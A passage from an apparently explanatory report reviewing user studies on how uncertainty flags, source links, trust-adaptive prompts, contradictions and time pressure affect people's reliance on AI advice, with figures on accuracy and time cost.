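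One of the simplest steps is to ask people for their own decision before they see the advice. This takes little time on a yes-or-no question, but a writer who had to produce a draft before seeing the assistant's would lose most of the time the assistant saves. Noting the main points first would be quicker. A doctor who had written "possible blood clot, see today" before opening the assistant's reply could compare the two, and might notice if the reply left this out. None of the experiments on drafts tested this method.

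### Interventions that depend on the user's trust

A step that appears every time also delays people who are already being careful. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested an assistant that intervened only when a user's trust was very high or very low. Lay participants answered 30 school science questions, and doctors made 30 diagnoses from patients' symptoms. A simulated AI gave them advice with a confidence score, in the usual two-stage design. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

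Doctors' trust in the AI affected how they treated its next piece of advice. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. This suggests that the same doctor may sometimes need encouragement to use the advice and sometimes a reason to doubt it.

The simplest intervention was a delay. When trust was above 8, participants answering science questions had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice before they could decide, which reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was below 5, participants saw the message "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds before the advice appeared, which did little good. Only the first delay gave people advice to consider while they waited, but that may not be why the effects differed, because the two delays were meant to solve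 opposite problems.

When participants' trust was low, the assistant gave reasons for its advice, which reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and raised accuracy by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, it gave reasons why the advice might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. These figures cover only disagreements between the participant and the AI at moments of very low or very high trust, and the gains across all disagreements were smaller. Participants also had to wait 15 seconds before they could act on advice that came with supporting reasons, so the wait may explain part of the gains when trust was low.

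Always giving explanations was generally less helpful, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. An adaptive assistant also takes less time, because it slows people down only when their trust is high. A 10-second pause on all 30 problems would add five minutes to the session.

The size of the gains is uncertain. Each group had only 20 or 30 people. An intervention can also change how much people trust the AI later in the session, so the high-trust moments in one group may not be comparable with those in another.

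Measuring a user's trust would also be hard for a writing assistant. These participants rated their trust after every problem, having just learned whether the AI was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, but their estimates weren't accurate enough to show when to intervene. The simulated AI was wrong on 29% of problems in one version and 36% in the other. With a much more reliable assistant, high trust would usually be justified, and intervening would mostly waste people's time.

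### Sources as a cheaper check

Developers can also make a warning more worthwhile by speeding up each check. In the experiment with travel emails, the average check took 44 seconds. At that speed, the two figures in the invented example fall from 6 minutes to about 2 and from 53 minutes to about 20.

Links to sources are one way to speed up checking. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested them with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw answers from a fictional AI that was right half the time, along with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

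| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Minutes when the AI was right | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Minutes when the AI was wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

Explanations led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone improved people's judgment, leading them to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Sources added about 21 seconds per question on average and raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, which works out to about four extra minutes for each additional correct answer.

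Most assistants already explain their answers, so the effect of adding sources to an explanation matters more in practice. Sources helped less in this case, adding 18 seconds and raising accuracy by about 4 points, or roughly eight minutes for each additional correct answer. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, each additional correct answer would take about 11 minutes. These estimates are rough because some of the underlying differences are small enough to be due to chance.

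People varied widely around the average. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had them. When people opened a link, they spent 2.11 minutes on the question and were right 60.1% of the time, compared with 1.08 minutes and 49.2% when they didn't. More careful people may be more likely to open links, so opening them may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

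Checking also caught errors much less reliably than in the invented example. Kim and colleagues reported that the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, yet when the AI was wrong, people who opened a link still got 63% of the questions wrong. If a two-minute check caught only 37% of errors, checking a flagged claim would save time on average only if an error wasted more than about 15 minutes. For an unflagged claim, the error would have to waste more than about 2 hours and 20 minutes. Most people got these questions wrong in a pilot test, so the AI's errors may have been easier to believe than most.

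People may also check more often when someone is watching. In a preliminary study, 16 people used ChatGPT while explaining their thinking to a researcher, and they opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The questions and the tool also differed, but studies with an observer probably overestimate how much people check when they are alone.

Sources made people more confident in their final answers even when the AI was wrong. When the wrong answer came with no explanation, average confidence was 5.43 out of 7 with sources and 4.92 without. The added confidence came with better answers in this experiment, but broken or irrelevant links might raise confidence without helping anyone find an error.

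### Contradictions people can see

Some errors take almost no time to check because the answer contradicts itself. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one wrong answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also included populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions like this.

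People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The time they took didn't differ significantly between the two. This makes contradictions attractive to highlight, since the reader doesn't have to look anything up. But only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so we can't tell from this experiment how often people would reject a right answer because its explanation contradicted itself.

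Contradictions can be easier to spot when an assistant shows its work. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of their paper, reports that the researchers noticed this while designing their experiments. Telling the model to show its work made inconsistencies visible, and the range of typical values helped people recognize odd ones. They didn't test this separately, and their results suggest that it isn't enough. The tool in the first experiment had the same instruction, but everyone who got the wrong answer about the 4Runner accepted it, despite its implausibly small cargo space. The red highlighting in the second experiment helped partly because it drew attention to the suspicious number.

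### Time pressure

In principle, flags should be most valuable to someone with a deadline. A writer with 20 minutes left can check 10 of the 100 claims in the invented draft. On average, they will find one error if they choose claims at random and 3.5 if they choose among the flagged ones.

People in a hurry may not check at all, as the earlier reasoning experiment with a time limit and the survey of knowledge workers both suggest.

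Time pressure also makes slower interventions less attractive. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared advice shown immediately with advice shown only after people had made their own decision. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice immediately were significantly faster. In some circumstances they were also just as accurate, so deciding first would have taken longer without improving accuracy. Over-reliance among people who decided first rose marginally under time pressure, but according to the paper, this probably depends on how rushed people were at each stage.

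These experiments varied how much time people had or the order of the steps, but not whether people saw an uncertainty message. So they don't show whether someone with ten minutes to a deadline would use these messages to choose what to check, or ignore them to save time.

### Errors, time and coverage together

Studies rarely measure errors, time and coverage together. Spatharioti and colleagues measured errors and time, and Kim and colleagues did the same in both experiments, but their assistants answered every question. The experiment with wildlife photographs measured errors when the AI declined, but not how long people took.

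Bo and colleagues came closest, because they measured accuracy and time on task, and their "implicit answer" reduced coverage by leaving out the conclusion. But they left it out on every question, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an assistant holds back only its doubtful answers.

The invented draft shows why all three measures matter. Suppose the assistant leaves out the 20 doubtful claims instead of flagging them. Coverage falls to 80%, and 3 errors remain, as many as when the writer checks every flag. If each replacement claim takes five minutes to find, replacing all 20 takes 100 minutes. With flags, the writer spends 75 minutes, 40 checking the 20 claims and 35 replacing the 7 wrong ones. Leaving the claims out is faster only if a replacement takes less than about three minutes or the text doesn't need the missing claims. But a writer who ignores the flags keeps the 7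 errors among the flagged claims.
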